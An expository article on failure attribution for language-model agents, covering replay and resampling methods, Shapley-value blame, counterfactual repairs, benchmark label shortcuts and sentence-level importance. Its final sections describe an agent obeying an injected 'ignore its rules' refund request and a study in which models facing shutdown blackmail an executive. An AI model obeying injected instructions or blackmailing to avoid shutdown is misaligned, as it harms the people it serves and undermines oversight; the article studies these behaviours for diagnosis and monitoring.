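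An analyst can't list every action available to a language-model agent. A message of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible versions, almost all of them gibberish. Comparing the agent's action with the worst action or a uniformly random one therefore means little. The model outputs probabilities for text instead of action values, so the analyst has to estimate values by replay, which takes a lot of computation. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Testing one alternative at every step of a 66-step run, with five continuations after the alternative and five after the agent's own action, would take 660 continuations, many of them dozens of steps long.

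Most researchers therefore look for a single decisive step in each failed run, a task they call failure attribution, but they do not all define that step the same way.

### Three rules, three steps

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. It defines that step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, as do *Who Broke the System?* and *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead uses the latest step at which resampling the agent's action still changes the outcome. An analyst can also pick the step with the largest drop in the estimated chance of success, which Shen and colleagues measured in failed software repairs.

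Suppose a language-model agent plans the delivery robot's trips, and one parcel goes to a customer's old address. The table shows how likely new continuations from each step are to succeed.

| Step | What the agent did | Action drawn again | Own action kept | Action corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipped the customer's note about moving | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Took the address from an outdated list | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
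| 3 | Planned a route | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Sent the robot despite an address warning | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Reported that the delivery was complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Who&When rule picks step 1, because reading the note would nearly always have saved the delivery. The chance of success drops most at step 2, from 0.70 to 0.25. Shah's rule picks step 4, the last point at which another draw could still have led to success. A developer rewriting the agent's instructions might start with the skipped note, while someone who approves actions before they take effect would care most about the ignored warning.

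The Who&When rule also needs a baseline when the agent's behavior is partly random. If the run had begun with a greeting, replacing it with a different greeting would have led to success 80% of the time, because the agent usually gets this task right. Without a baseline, the earliest correction that seems to work is often a change to the first step of the run.

### Drawing a step again

Shah's method treats a run as a structural causal model. It keeps all the steps before step $k$, draws the action at step $k$ again from the same language model, and lets the agent continue many times. The share of bad outcomes, with a confidence interval, shows how much the new draw changed the outcome.

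Resampling one step also means resampling every later step. In the example, resampling step 3 rescues a quarter of the runs because the agent gets another chance to heed the warning at step 4, even though the route makes no difference. The effect is largest at step 1, where the agent gets another chance at every step. Shah therefore ignores the size of the effect and picks the latest step where the effect's confidence interval excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment.

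The rescue rate at a step is the value of the state before it under the agent's own policy. The point of commitment is the last step at which the agent has a measurable chance of success, just before a dead end for that agent. Whether a chance is measurable depends on the number of rollouts. If the true rescue rate at a step is 5%, there is a 60% chance that ten rollouts will all fail, in which case the rule will pick an earlier step.

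New draws from the same model also miss any mistake the model always makes, for the same reason that own-policy advantages miss the robot's choice of lane B. If the agent always ignored address warnings, drawing step 4 again would never rescue the run. Shah's rule would move back to step 2, and the developer would not learn that the agent ignores warnings.

A fairer test would avoid the problem with step 3 by resampling the later steps in both arms, keeping the agent's own action in one and replacing it in the other. The route's effect is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, as it should be.

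### Dividing the blame between two errors

Single-step tests also give misleading answers when a failure needs two errors, as with the two valves. For these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent draws the others again. With two relevant steps, 0 and 1, the share of step 0 is

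$$\phi_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{0\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{0,1\}) - v(\{1\})\big]$$

This averages what step 0 adds when the analyst fixes it first and what it adds when step 1 is already fixed. Longer runs need an average over all possible orders of fixing the steps, but the number of orders grows so quickly that Shah samples them at random.

Shah tested the method on a three-step synthetic model in which the outcome is bad only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong. The total to divide among the steps was 0.91, which implies that steps 0 and 1 each go wrong in 30% of new draws. The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.09 with neither step held at its wrong value, 0.30 with one held and 1 with both held. The exact share for each of these two steps is (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. Shah's sampled estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, which doesn't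 affect the outcome.

Resampling one step at a time gives an effect of 0.91 for step 0, because step 1 is then resampled too, and 0.70 for step 1. These add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect. The point-of-commitment rule would attribute the failure to step 1 alone, although both errors were necessary.

Shah checked both methods only against synthetic models with known causes. This is a sensible first test, since nobody knows the true shares in a real run. In a real run, changing a message but keeping the recorded reply can also produce a conversation that makes no sense.

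### Proposing a correction

A second model can suggest better actions, including ones the agent would never choose. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose three small corrections for each step they tested. They counted a step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction turned the run into a success, and kept the successful correction that changed the fewest words.

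The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52% for school mathematics, 45% for medical questions that required browsing, 41% for programming and 22% for hard web searches. Bonagiri and colleagues call these repairs validated, but they ran the corrected version only for the programming tasks. For the other three, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so 354 of the 555 repairs are only predicted.

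Two comparisons also make the total less impressive. In programming, a simpler method that asks the model to criticize and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, though it made larger edits than CausalFlow. In mathematics, the structured log that CausalFlow requires lowered the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only restored it to 88.1%. CausalFlow did better in the two browsing tasks, where rewriting the whole answer repaired at most 17% of failures.

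With three attempts per step, a correction can also seem to work by chance. If an agent would recover without help in 20% of continuations, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time even if the corrections don't help.

Canale and Soulis control for luck with a placebo. They restore the state before the chosen step, make the proposed replacement and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract:

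$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Each $Y_j$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score estimates the difference between the values of two chosen actions under the agent's own policy, so it is an action gap for that pair. In the misdirected parcel example, the score would be 0.25 at step 1, 0.65 at step 2, 0 at step 3 and 1.00 at step 4.

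The runs took place in a simulated online shop, where agents refunded customers, handled recalls and corrected stock records. Thirteen models each read the 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Replacements from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but no difference between two models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five runs that no model repaired.

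In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine models corrected the run by rewriting the email at step 43. With these rewrites, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a specific order at step 34, which produced three successes, compared with none with the placebo. Issuing a different refund at step 42 produced no successes, compared with three with the placebo. Five continuations are too few to compare the two useful corrections precisely, but a benchmark that allowed only one correct answer would have marked one of them wrong.

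Knowing that a run failed makes the diagnosis easier. In a second test, five models watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one action, just before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs, but by only 30.6 points when it intervened live on the same runs. It often stepped in early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between diagnosing finished runs and intervening live.

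### From 14% to about half

Replay is still rare in benchmarks, and most published results measure agreement with labels. When Who&When appeared in 2025, the best methods identified the labeled step in only about 14% of runs. Results from late 2026 are much higher.

The method in *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the decisive step in 52.7% of all 184 runs. It first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then traces suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects, and asks a model which error, if corrected, would have saved the run. The same model, GLM-5.2, found the decisive step in only 17.9% of runs when it read the whole record and named one step.

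Stronger models narrow this gap without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several leading models directly. The table shows results for the two parts of the benchmark, which are runs by automatically generated teams of agents (9 steps on average) and runs by hand-crafted systems (29 steps on average).

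| Source | Approach | Generated teams | Hand-crafted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Best directly prompted model | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | Internal signals, no step labels for training | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | Internal signals, trained on labeled runs | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The order of these rows is uncertain because the tests used different subsets of a small benchmark. The 39.3% is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 28, so a single run changes the score by about 3.6 percentage points. The two best prompted results also come from different models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8.

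Methods that judge each step of a run separately often pick out a failed attempt to recover from a mistake instead of the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover, and those failed attempts look worse than the click. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by first scoring how unusual each step looks in a model's internal representations. They then raise the scores of earlier steps that unusual later steps drew on, using the model's attention to measure dependence. The method trains without step labels but needs some to choose its settings.

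Long runs, where a developer would benefit most from help, remain difficult. The accuracy of Deng and colleagues' method fell to 17.2% on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps.

A model's internal activations may also contain more information about the mistake than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the faulty step from the activations of small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the runs by generated teams, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the model. They interpret this gap as knowledge that is missing from the model's answers. But the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labeled runs, so part of the gap may come from learning what labeled steps tend to look like.

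### When a label gives itself away

Labeling runs by hand is slow, and reasonable people can disagree about which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from 2026, avoids both problems by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting an error at a known step and letting the run continue. The resulting 12,326 labeled failures are drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and include images and video as well as text.

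Scores on this benchmark are high. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on 1,251 text runs after training on other runs from the benchmark.

Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a method can score highly without understanding the run. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that reads each step alone, without seeing the task or the other steps. For two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, it identified the faulty step from the agent's written reasoning in 95% and 100% of runs. One of these systems supplies just over half of the benchmark's text runs.

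In the other system, which plays a text game, the injected error left an even simpler clue. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while models not trained on the labels lost at most 9.

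Such clues may therefore explain much of Jin and colleagues' 91.4% score. The same method was right less than half the time on Who&When, where the errors arose naturally and the training runs came from elsewhere.

Natural failures can have predictable labels too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. In three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and nothing they had done before that made the goal unreachable, so the convention was to label the step where they stopped.

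Naagarajan and Streif use replay to look for a decisive step, which they define as the first change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. This standard is stricter than Shah's because it requires a dead end even under the best policy, while Shah's depends on what the agent itself would do. Only 66 of one agent's 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The share ranged from 2% in retail tasks to 36% in airline tasks, and reached 87% for a different agent on a telecom benchmark. In failures that had a decisive step, always picking the last step as the decisive one did little better than chance.

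Something might still have helped the other 89%. An agent that gives up can succeed if someone makes it continue, and the last step is then a good place to intervene. But always choosing the last step does worse when the score depends on repair. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol do this, its improvement over the placebo fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

They also checked how well a model's agreement with a label predicts its ability to repair a run. The label was the step most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the label most often, in 87% of runs, but came eighth out of thirteen at repairing them. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43.

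### Which sentence settled the answer

A single step can contain pages of reasoning, and the decisive moment may be one sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by resampling. They let a model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. They then compare the final answers with those from continuations that include the original sentence:

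$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement and $A$ the final answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. The later sentences are resampled in both sets of continuations, so a sentence's score doesn't rise merely because it comes before an important one.

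The condition on meaning matters because the replacement a model generates often only rephrases the original sentence. Suppose a sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9, but four out of five replacements are rephrasings. Without the filter, the average chance of a correct answer after replacement would be 0.8, and the sentence would seem to add 0.1 instead of 0.5.

In one example, a model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first of those 20 is a zero, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially leads toward 20. The decisive step is a sentence in which it proposes converting the number to decimal to find the answer another way. The calculations that follow are necessary, but the model will usually carry them out once it has chosen this approach.

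This pattern held more widely. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier idea tended to have the most influence, and those that carried out a calculation had less.

Entropy takes much less compute to measure, since the model's probabilities are available at every token, but it doesn't measure whether a choice affects the answer. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", the entropy is 0.69, although the answer will be the same either way. If it multiplies with probability 0.95 and divides with probability 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, even though the choice decides the answer. Ranking tokens by entropy would put the synonyms first. Grouping continuations by meaning before calculating entropy keeps synonyms from raising it, but still doesn't show whether two different ideas lead to different answers.

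### Reasoning before blackmail

The outcome under study does not have to be a failed task. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah's method identifies the decision as the point of commitment. Resampling the later step that issued the refund would hardly change anything, because the agent had already decided. An analyst can also edit the customer's message and rerun the agent to test whether the hidden instruction caused the decision.

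Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, apply resampling to a more serious harm, blackmail. In their scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. These models often mention a wish to keep running in their reasoning, so a reader of the transcript would naturally take that wish to be the motive.

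To test this, Macar and colleagues resampled individual sentences in the reasoning and measured how the likelihood of blackmail changed. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect. The model was about as likely to choose blackmail when it wrote something else in their place.

A model can also restate an idea after an analyst removes the sentence that expressed it, which makes the sentence seem less important than it is. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled whenever similar content reappeared, and counted how many rounds keeping it out took. Important statements of a plan tended to reappear repeatedly, but removing them permanently had a large effect.

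Resampling also worked better than editing the reasoning by hand. Sentences written by a researcher had small and unstable effects on the model's decisions, possibly because the model would never have written them itself. Choosing a suitable sentence from the model's own samples avoids this problem.

These results measure how much the sentences influence the decision, not whether the model has a motive. When a sentence about the shutdown threat disappears from the reasoning, the threat is still in the emails and can affect the decision through other parts of the reasoning. Testing the threat's own effect would require changing the scenario. The study does show that a monitor that checks only for talk of self-preservation may be relying on a poor signal of what the model will do.

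### Training on the steps that matter

Training methods for language-model agents often give every action in a run the same credit for the result. If 3 of 60 actions decided the outcome, the other 57 are still reinforced or discouraged as if they had too. *CARL* addresses this by training only on actions that seem critical, which also saves computation. *CARL* reports better performance and greater efficiency.

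*CARL* identifies critical actions by their entropy, which can be high even when the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. Entropy is also low when an agent is confident in its worst mistake, so training would skip the step that most needs to change. *Critical-State RL* avoids this by relying on an early success or failure signal, but it works only in states that have such a signal.

Attribution can also improve an agent without changing the model. Deng and colleagues added their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written instructions for later ones. The system learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks, and they tested the instructions on another 100. They tried two models, each starting once with instructions written by a person and once with instructions written by a model. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis of failures, and the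 largest gain was from 63% to 78%. A difference of 6 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance, but all four comparisons favored the new diagnoses.

Bonagiri and colleagues propose pairing each failed step with its correction to train a model to prefer the correction. The quality of this data depends on how the researchers checked the corrections. In programming tasks, the corrections passed tests, but in browsing tasks, another model only predicted that they would work.
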